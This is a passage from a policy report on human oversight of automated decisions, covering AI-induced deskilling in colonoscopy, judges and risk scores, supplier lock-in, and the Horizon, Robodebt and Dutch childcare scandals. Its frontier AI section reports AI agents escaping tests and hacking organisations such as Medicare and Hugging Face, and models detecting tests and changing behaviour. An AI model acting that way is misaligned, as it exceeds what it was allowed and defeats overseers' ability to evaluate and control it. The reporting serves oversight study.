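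Even if AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues say that the skills of such experienced people are unlikely to change much over a few months. They use this point to discount other changes over time, but it also makes it doubtful that the doctors forgot how to recognize an adenoma. The doctors may have searched less actively because they were used to waiting for the AI's marker. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that reliance on the AI left doctors less focused and motivated without it.

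*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients who had a polyp (a growth of any type) of at least 5 millimeters, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

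| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (while also using AI on other days) |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after its removal) |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after its removal) |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been at the start, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below this interval, so a decline that large looks unlikely among these Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one remains possible.

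The two results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline might be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they were largely ignoring the tool, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

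The explanation that the effect is temporary does not fit all the evidence. A three-year study of 53 doctors also compared examinations with and without AI during the same period. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving at examinations without AI, while the others showed no significant change. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six people.

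*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. In a later exchange of letters, the Polish researchers described their work as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

People do not always defer to software. Some American criminal courts give judges risk scores such as COMPAS. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on these scores and found little sign that judges rely on them too much. The scores have had a modest effect on decisions at most, and judges often depart from the recommendations.

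The strongest evidence is a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment score, with a sample of 1,891, analyzed by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), among others. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but this figure does not measure the score's influence, because they would have made many of the same decisions without it. The trial measured that influence by comparing them with judges who did not receive the score, and it found no significant difference in how often the two groups misjudged whether a defendant would reoffend.

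Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report a 2024 study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of a Virginia sentencing tool that identified low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. The tool's influence fell over time, whereas it would have risen if judges had increasingly deferred to the tool.

Judges who override the software do not necessarily catch its errors. In Virginia, judges tended to depart from the tool in favor of people who were married or employed, but they gave longer sentences to Black defendants. In another study, of 62 judges making bail decisions, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they noticed relevant details such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse and were, for example, more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor guide to misconduct.

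Judges are also unlike most people who review software's output. They have secure positions and wide discretion, hear arguments from lawyers on both sides, and can pass sentence without a score. A caseworker with 400 results to approve has none of these advantages. The research covers only a few fairly simple tools, mostly in the United States. It shows that people do not inevitably defer to software, but it is weak evidence about staff at an agency that could not manage without its software.

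### Why few overrides can be good or bad news

The *override rate*, the share of results that reviewers change, depends on both the software's errors and how closely reviewers check its results. A low rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the software is accurate, though an agency may cite it as evidence. In the following invented example, two agencies each make 10,000 decisions, and their reviewers never override a correct result.

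| | Accurate software, careful reviewers | Inaccurate software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software | 100 | 900 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 90 | 90 |
| Errors left standing | 10 | 810 |

Both agencies have an override rate of 0.9 percent, but one leaves 81 times as many errors uncorrected. The number of overrides does not show which agency this is, but the agencies could place known errors among ordinary cases and count how many the reviewers catch.

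A high override rate is ambiguous too. Reviewers may be catching many mistakes, or they may be replacing correct results with their own prejudices, as some of the departures in Virginia might suggest.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Reviewers can form their own judgment before they see the software's. The caseworker would work out the claimant's income from the payslips before looking at the software's figure, so a difference between the two would stand out. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, designing a task so that people must think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one in which people decided first. The designs reduced over-reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. The arguments for both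 answers in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment served a similar purpose and had a similar benefit when the model was wrong.

Reviewers who decide a case before seeing the software's answer take nearly as long as they would without the software, so an agency that bought it to save money will be tempted to skip this step. The agency could require it for a random sample of cases, which would also let it keep estimating the software's error rate. With 400 cases a day, a 5 percent sample would mean 20 full calculations, or two hours' work at six minutes each.

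There is a strong case for lowering reviewers' caseloads, but less direct evidence that it works. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that automation bias gets worse when people have more to think about at once. This suggests that lighter workloads would help. However, participants in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment could research the answers and still became more confident in wrong ones. More time helps reviewers who know what to check, such as the original payslip.

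Regular practice without the system would address the problem Bainbridge described. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They think it can be reasonable for doctors to practice a task less once AI does it reliably, as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when it fails or misleads them.

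None of these studies tested such practice as a remedy, and the Polish results give a reason to doubt that switching the AI off is enough. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 examinations, or 47 percent, without it. If AI caused the decline, this much unaided work did not prevent it. Practice might work better if doctors also learned what they had missed, for example from a colleague who reviewed the recording. At a benefit agency, practice sessions could also test the fallback.

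Zerilli and colleagues report that telling judges about a risk tool's low accuracy may have reduced automation bias in simulated trials. They also report that people use algorithms more critically when they have to answer for their decisions. But it is unfair to hold a caseworker accountable if her quota makes careful review impossible.

The power to stop a system is the hardest remedy to evaluate, because the studies above do not compare reviewers who have it with reviewers who do not. The judges could ignore their scores and often did, but this did not make all of them more accurate. Zerilli and colleagues recommend preventing staff from changing individual results when the software is clearly better than people at the task, because their changes could make the results worse.

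This advice carries a risk for the claimant with back wages, because software can be better than caseworkers on average and still be wrong about every case of one type. One compromise would limit staff's power to change individual results but let them halt a group of similar refusals until someone has examined them. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight, in which some people check single results as they appear and others look for patterns across many cases. A senior caseworker who saw 300 refusals involving one-off payments would be more likely to suspect the rule than a colleague who saw only one.

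She would also need a way to process those claims without the software. If the agency can pay them by hand, halting the refusals will take staff time and perhaps lead to some overpayments. Otherwise, 300 people will wait for their rent money until the supplier repairs the fault, and her managers may tell her to let the refusals go out.

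## Can auditors and regulators oversee systems they cannot inspect or replace?

A caseworker who halts a batch of doubtful refusals needs some other way to pay those claims. A regulator who orders the same halt from outside needs one too, and starts out knowing less. She has to get information about the software, often from a supplier that would rather keep it private, and then understand it. If she finds a fault, she needs a sanction she can use without doing too much harm. All three are harder when an agency relies heavily on a supplier.

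### Information that belongs to the supplier

A benefit agency can show an auditor the code of a program it wrote itself, but may have no code to show if it rents the program. The supplier may also claim that its method is a trade secret, as the companies behind COMPAS and the Houston teacher ratings did. It is reasonable to worry that competitors could copy a published method, but that is a weaker reason to refuse an auditor who has promised confidentiality. Rost thinks forced disclosure would solve much of the problem with COMPAS, because anyone with statistical training could assess such a simple tool. He also notes that nobody in the United States systematically investigates errors in algorithmic sentencing.

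Contracts can be a bigger obstacle to auditors than secrecy. An audit office may have legal power over an agency but not over the private company that supplies its software, so auditors see only what the agency is entitled to see. If the contract doesn't let the agency inspect the software, auditors may have to rely on user manuals and the supplier's assurances. Some courts also presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't.

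Large customers also sign contracts that limit their oversight of suppliers. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, investigated their agreement with Microsoft and reported in 2020 that they had no meaningful audit rights and too little control over the subcontractors that processed their data. It also found that Microsoft could change the terms on its own.

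Some governments publish lists of the systems they use. In November 2025 Canada released a federal register of 409 AI systems in 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all the entries and concluded that the register offers "visibility without contestability". Readers can find out what a system is for and who developed it, but usually not how staff learn to use its results or deal with doubtful ones. For example, Canada's border agency uses a tool that draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travelers and goods. Travelers can't learn from the register whether an officer must act on a flag, and it gives them no way to challenge one.

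The government relied on outside vendors to develop 38.1 percent of the systems in the register. Microsoft alone developed 46 of these, or about three in ten. The entries for some vendor-built systems give very little detail about data sources and users. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool immigration officials use to process visa applications, in the register under that name.

Das and colleagues studied what departments wrote about the systems, not how the systems perform. People may also have rights of appeal under other rules. About 86 percent of the systems are for government employees, and the public has little reason to challenge, for example, a translation tool. An auditor could still use the list to decide which systems to inspect.

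*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty that binds an agency from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but the state's framework expressly creates no enforceable right. US federal agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI systems since 2020. A 2024 memorandum also required agencies to tell people about AI use and let those people opt out, but its 2025 replacement dropped both requirements. The replacement kept the requirements for inventories, human oversight and appeals, though people are less likely to appeal against a system they do not know about.

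### Staff who can understand the answer

An agency that buys its software may stop hiring people who can write or test it, and its best engineers may leave to work for the supplier. The agency then has to ask the supplier whether the software is working.

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, became dependent in this way. From 2004 a group of companies led by Capgemini ran most of its technology under a contract called Aspire, which had cost £7.9 billion by March 2014. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that year that the authority had relied too heavily on the suppliers' technical skills until 2012, which had limited its ability to manage the contract. The authority went on collecting taxes throughout. While a supplier performs well, a customer can lose the expertise it needs to question a bill or a design without noticing the loss.

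Overseers can also lose expertise or never have enough. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes a dilemma that American government has faced since the railroads. Complex technology requires expert agencies, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to follow what the experts do. They have increasingly checked procedure instead, such as whether the agency kept records and gave reasons. Caputo writes that the government is now cutting its expert staff while its agencies report 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

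He also thinks AI could help overseers by searching enormous records and identifying the assumptions behind decisions. Under one of his proposals, agencies would keep a file on how they tested and updated each system, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI to a set standard. Judges would not have to assess the software themselves, but someone would still have to judge whether the audit was sound. An overseer who relied on AI to do that could also become dependent on a supplier, as a complaints office can.

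### A shutdown nobody can afford

Suppose the back-wages fault costs claimants $500,000 a month and replacing the software would take 18 months. If a regulator switched the software off and the agency had no fallback, late payments would cost claimants $6 million a month. Over the 18 months, the shutdown would cost claimants $108 million to prevent $9 million in losses. The supplier can do the same calculation, so it has little reason to take the threat of a shutdown seriously. If a fallback reduced the cost of a shutdown to $300,000 a month, the total would be $5.4 million, less than the losses prevented, and the threat would be credible.

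A shutdown is even harder when a few suppliers dominate the market. If 200 agencies use the same product, a regulator who bans it because of a fault at one of them will disrupt the other 199. Fines leave the service running, but an agency's fine is paid with public money, and a supplier may recover its own fine by charging more to customers who cannot switch.

Regulators can still find sanctions that work. Britain's police, fire and ambulance services communicate through a radio network called Airwave, which the government had planned to replace by 2019, but the replacement was years late. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority found that the Home Office was locked in to Airwave's owner, Motorola, and was paying much more than it would have in a competitive market. Motorola had also held a contract to help build the replacement, although it earned more the longer Airwave stayed in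 use. The regulator capped Airwave's prices and expected this to save almost £200 million a year. The cap did not interrupt the service, but the emergency services still had no other network to use.

In March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection law. It gave the Commission nine months to stop certain data transfers but did not tell it to give up the software, partly to avoid compromising the Commission's work. The Commission and Microsoft made changes, and the Supervisor closed the case in 2025. The order was effective because the Commission could comply without replacing the product.

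### When the developer holds most of the evidence

All three needs are especially hard to meet with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Outsiders usually cannot observe a model during training, so regulators rely heavily on developers' own tests and incident reports.

These reports can take a long time to arrive. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents showing that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company therefore knew about the breach for at least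 29 of the 83 days before it told the government. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after that.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry it would welcome. A deadline could shorten the time a company takes to report an incident after discovering it, but not the time it takes to discover it. OpenAI also agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

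Few regulators could search a developer's records themselves, even with full access. OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialized processors and its own AI models to look for similar incidents in around 50 petabytes of data. The search cost more than $500,000 a day, or over $180 million a year at that rate.

Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behavior, so even an overseer with full access to the model and its training records could draw the wrong conclusion. But he compared only six arrangements, and the ones that govern the most capable AI also tend to have the weakest institutions, so he cannot tell whether the AI's capability or the weak institutions cause more of the difficulty.

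### What the EU has done with its powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model. The Commission also has scientific advisers, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

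The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 29. Some were about safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The AI Office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their agents broke out of tests and hacked other organizations. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In December the Commission had still "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, a spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Unnamed sources expected formal proceedings that month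 or in January. The Commission had therefore not used its power to test a model in either case.

The companies may dispute its authority. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, whereas these incidents happened during testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market.

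The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual sales. It can also seek a model's withdrawal from the market, but this would hurt European businesses and agencies that rely on the model. Bloomberg warns that even the investigations may increase tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

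In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees have office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize publicly.

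In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. METR and Goodfire will also take part.

The access is narrower than the September promise suggested. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees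 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes the team's right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that OpenAI did not keep its promise.

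Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors work for a public authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can publish a warning but cannot stop a training run. The developer also decides which evaluators to invite. Some evaluators have business interests to consider as well. Accenture, which Anthropic pays as an evaluator, runs a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

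Earlier reviews provide more evidence than these new programs. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and expected the company to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed. Four developers also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

The review of the Hugging Face attack showed how hard outside oversight can be. Three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More time on site would help, but the reviewers would still need a way to check their AI tools.

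A court may be able to impose consequences that evaluators cannot. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What audit rights, portability and technical staff cost

In the earlier invented example, the supplier could ignore a $300,000 fault because switching would cost the benefit agency $2 million. The agency could pay to regain some control over the supplier. A contractual right to audit the software would help find the fault, but would not make the supplier repair it.

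Agencies can reduce the cost of audits by sharing them. If an audit cost $100,000, it would add a quarter to the price of one agency's $400,000 contract, but 20 agencies sharing it would pay $5,000 each. Agencies can also get better terms by bargaining together. In 2019 the Dutch justice ministry negotiated stronger privacy protections from Microsoft for the Dutch central government, and the European Data Protection Supervisor encouraged EU institutions to seek similar ones. But an audit covers only the version that the auditors examined, and the supplier may update the software a week later.

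A *portability clause* makes leaving cheaper by requiring the supplier to hand over the agency's records in a format that other software can read, and perhaps to help with the move. In the example, the agency could credibly threaten to leave only if the clause brought the cost of switching below $300,000. The clause may not achieve this, because moving the records is only part of switching. The new product must also apply the same benefit rules, staff must learn to use it, and the agency may have to run both systems for several months. The supplier may also charge more if it is less sure of keeping the customer.

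The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching and bans switching charges from January 2027. Customers will still have to pay for training and for rebuilding whatever the new product lacks. They can only find out whether a switching clause works by trying to move some records, preferably before they need to leave.

An agency would benefit most from having its own technical staff. They could interpret what the supplier discloses, test its explanations and keep a fallback running, which would also make sanctions more credible. But five engineers at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, two and a half times the value of the contract. Small agencies could share a team, while large ones can justify their own. Britain's tax authority, for example, set up a technology company in 2015 to bring some of the work back under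 its control.

Software built in-house still needs outside inspection, even though it involves no supplier's trade secrets. Canadian departments developed 43.3 percent of the systems in the federal register themselves. Across the whole register, Das and colleagues rarely found an explanation of how staff learn to recognize a system's mistakes.

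## What do four public failures show about delayed correction?

Four public failures are documented well enough to trace an error from the first warning to its correction. They are the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the algorithm that graded England's school exams in 2020. The software in all four was far simpler than today's AI models. Yet correcting Horizon took about 20 years, while the government withdrew the exam grades four days after pupils received them.

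In the table, "correction" is the event that stopped the practice or officially discredited it. Compensation mostly came later.

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm began | 2000, first prosecutions | 2015 pilot, national scheme from 2016 | By 2014 | August 13, 2020 |
| First credible warning | 1999, supplier's staff find false data | December 2014, government lawyers doubt the method is legal | March 2017, a tax authority lawyer advises compensation | July 11, 2020, a committee of MPs questions the model's fairness |
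| First prominent public warning | May 2009, magazine investigation | December 2016, press reports | August 2017, ombudsman's report | July 11, 2020, the same report |
| Correction | December 2019, High Court judgment | November 2019, government abandons the method | October 2019, top administrative court changes its reading of the law | August 17, 2020, government switches to teachers' grades |
| First warning to correction | About 20 years | 4 years 11 months | 2 years 7 months | 37 days |
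| Public warning to correction | 10 years 7 months | 2 years 11 months | 2 years 2 months | 37 days |

The length of each delay depends on which warning counts as credible. A lawyer for a group of Dutch parents was already objecting in 2014, and counting from then would roughly double the Dutch delay.

### Debts that existed only in the software

Postmasters run most British post offices under contract to the Post Office, which the government owns. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, a computer system that recorded each transaction and calculated how much money the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office treated the difference as the postmaster's debt, and sometimes as theft.

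The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded that bugs in Horizon could produce losses that were not real. Some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew this before the first branches received the software. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they started using it. The inquiry found that senior Post Office staff knew or should have known about the errors, but that the organization "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

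Williams estimates that British courts convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence, and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. Around 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. Many had never faced a criminal charge, but had paid the Post Office for imaginary losses or lost their branches. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams could not establish the cause of each death, but he considers the connection a real possibility.

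A postmaster's first channel was the Post Office's own helpline. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, called it 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office then sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the High Court ruled that he owed the money because he had signed the branch accounts. He also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

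Criminal courts did no better. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had argued that Horizon might be at fault and had asked for more of its records. Many others never had a trial where anyone could test the software. According to Williams, lawyers would have advised them that they would probably avoid prison if they admitted false accounting, but probably not if they were convicted of theft.

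The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven postmasters in May 2009, and the campaign group Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance formed later that year. Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed the firm and closed a mediation scheme for postmasters, as Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recounts.

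A joint lawsuit by about 555 people finally succeeded. The Post Office spent more than £100 million resisting it, but an investor paid the claimants' costs in return for a share of any winnings, so they could afford technical experts. They also obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which Castleton and Misra had never seen. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely without the postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. The case settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it, leaving the claimants with an average of roughly £20,000 each.

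The judgment did not itself overturn any convictions. Courts quashed the first ones in December 2020. Hundreds remained until May 2024, when Parliament quashed most of them by statute, after a television drama had made the scandal a national issue.

Compensation has also been slow. In the largest scheme, people applied to the Post Office itself, which made them an offer. In July 2025 Williams recommended that the government pay for applicants to get legal advice before choosing between a fixed sum and an individual assessment. He also recommended that the Post Office never offer less than an independent panel had advised. By October 2025 about 9,100 people had received more than £1.2 billion, according to Post Office chair Railton in *We apologise unreservedly*.

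The inquiry has not finished either. In July 2026, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes of his report were still "some months away", partly because he must give the people he criticizes a chance to respond. In mid-November the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry still listed only the first volume as published. The police are waiting for the full report before they recommend charges, according to Nick Wallis's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026). They hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028. They say they could miss that date by up to five years unless they nearly double their 111 investigators, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

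### A presumption that the computer was right

A legal presumption that computers work correctly made the postmasters' position worse. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a request for views on reform, describes how this rule came about. Section 69 of a 1984 law had required prosecutors who relied on a computer's record to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended abolishing this requirement. The presumption has applied since 2000. If the defendant can show that the computer may not have been working correctly, the prosecution has to prove that it was.

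A postmaster could therefore defeat the presumption in theory, but she needed evidence of a fault in software that only Fujitsu and the Post Office could examine. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* makes the same objection about computer evidence in general. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office itself had asked the Law Commission for the change. It also cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who traces the change to the mistaken beliefs that users can see most computer errors and that users cause most of them. Postmasters did not cause Horizon's bugs, and they saw only the false totals the bugs produced.

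It is less clear how many convictions the old rule would have prevented. Courts had not applied it strictly. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's testimony that a shop's tills had been working, although she was no computer expert. The Post Office could probably have found an employee or a Fujitsu engineer to give similar evidence about Horizon, and it did call engineers to testify at some trials. The rule would also have done little for people who pleaded guilty. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that would help the defense. If the Post Office had disclosed the known bugs, defendants could have used them to challenge the presumption.

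Reformers have to decide which evidence a new rule should cover. Almost every prosecution now involves digital material, and a requirement to prove that every phone and speed camera was working could overload the courts. The government suggested covering records that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detection program, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyzer readings.

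In early 2026 members of the House of Lords from several parties tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Their first proposal would have revived section 69. The second, which they debated on March 10, would have removed the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

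Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the postmasters since he was an MP, said a minister had given him the impression that she preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases. He called leaving the presumption in place an absurdity. He also cited her letter describing stricter requirements in other countries. In Germany, for example, a system must pass formal tests before a court can rely on its output. The supporters withdrew their proposal after the debate, so the presumption remained.

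New court rules could still help a future defendant considerably by making the prosecution hand over a system's error log at the start of the case. She would then have the evidence that Misra lacked. But rules for criminal trials would not protect someone in Castleton's position, because the Post Office sued him in a civil court. Arbuthnot asked for changes to the civil rules too.

### Tribunals that cancelled one debt at a time

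Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency every two weeks with the annual income on their tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not explain why, the software divided the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

In a simplified example, a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. Using her average income, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for A$5,850. She owes nothing, because she earned nothing while she was on benefits. To prove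 this, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the Robodebt scheme claimed 794,000 unfounded debts from 526,000 people. The scheme was illegal because average income does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and because the agency expected people to disprove debts for which it had no evidence. The government eventually had to repay or cancel A$1.75 billion. After a further settlement in 2025, the total cost reached A$2.4 billion.

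Government lawyers had advised in December 2014 that the method would probably need a change in the law, but ministers introduced it without one. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017, officials withheld that advice and gave a misleading account of the legal position. The ombudsman's report recommended clearer letters and better support for people who received them, but did not conclude that the debts were illegal. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of Australian public inquiry, established in 2023 that officials had misled the ombudsman.

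Tribunal members noticed the problem almost immediately. Carney, a law professor, was then also a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider the facts and law of a welfare decision. In March 2017 he ruled that an average alone could not establish a debt, and he decided several more cases the same way that year. Other members reached similar conclusions.

The agency cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases but kept sending bills to everyone else. The rulings came from the tribunal's first level, which did not publish its decisions or set binding precedents. The agency could have appealed to the second level, where a public decision would have shown whether the scheme was lawful, but it chose not to. The appeal process worked for each person who won, and the tribunal had identified the faulty rule, but nothing obliged the agency to stop using it.

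The government nearly avoided a court ruling in the same way. When Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, the agency reduced her debt to zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. It also dropped the debt of a second woman, Deanna Amato, but the government had already taken her tax refund to pay it. She could still claim interest on that money, so her case continued. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone. Eight days later it conceded in court that Amato's debt had been invalid.

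British lawyers have noticed a similar pattern. Leslie (2024), in *AI and automation*, reports that public bodies often resolve a client's problem before a case over an automated decision reaches court, leaving a possibly illegal system in use. The client may accept because she needs the benefit this month or does not want to fight the agency that pays it.

Carney thinks later reforms in Australia have restored adequate ways to correct individual decisions but do too little about errors that affect many people at once. He is not a neutral observer, because he was a tribunal member whose rulings the government ignored. But the agency lost individual cases for more than two years without changing the scheme, which supports his second point.

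### Judges who thought the law left them no choice

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare, and in the 2010s it searched aggressively for fraud. From 2013, a self-learning risk model selected some claims for staff to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model used nationality as a risk factor and gave staff a score without the reasons behind it. The authority also suspected whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency.

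Parents who made small mistakes could lose the entire benefit. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 a year, the benefit covered €8,000 and a mother owed the other €2,000. If she could prove that she had paid only €1,500 of her share, the authority could demand the whole €8,000 back. Many families went into debt, and some lost their homes. An early official estimate put the number of parents harmed at about 26,000, and the compensation program has since recognized many more.

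Parents could appeal to a court and then to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. For years the Council agreed with the tax authority that the law required full repayment, so judges could not reduce a demand even when it was disproportionate. Lower courts mostly followed the Council's interpretation. Judges also tended to trust the tax authority's files, although the authority sometimes left out documents that would have helped the parents.

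In October 2019 the Council changed its position. It ruled that the authority could reduce the benefit in proportion to what a parent had failed to pay, and that it had to consider how a repayment demand would affect her. Parliament had not changed the relevant law, so the Council could have read it this way earlier. In a 2021 review of its own work, the Council acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

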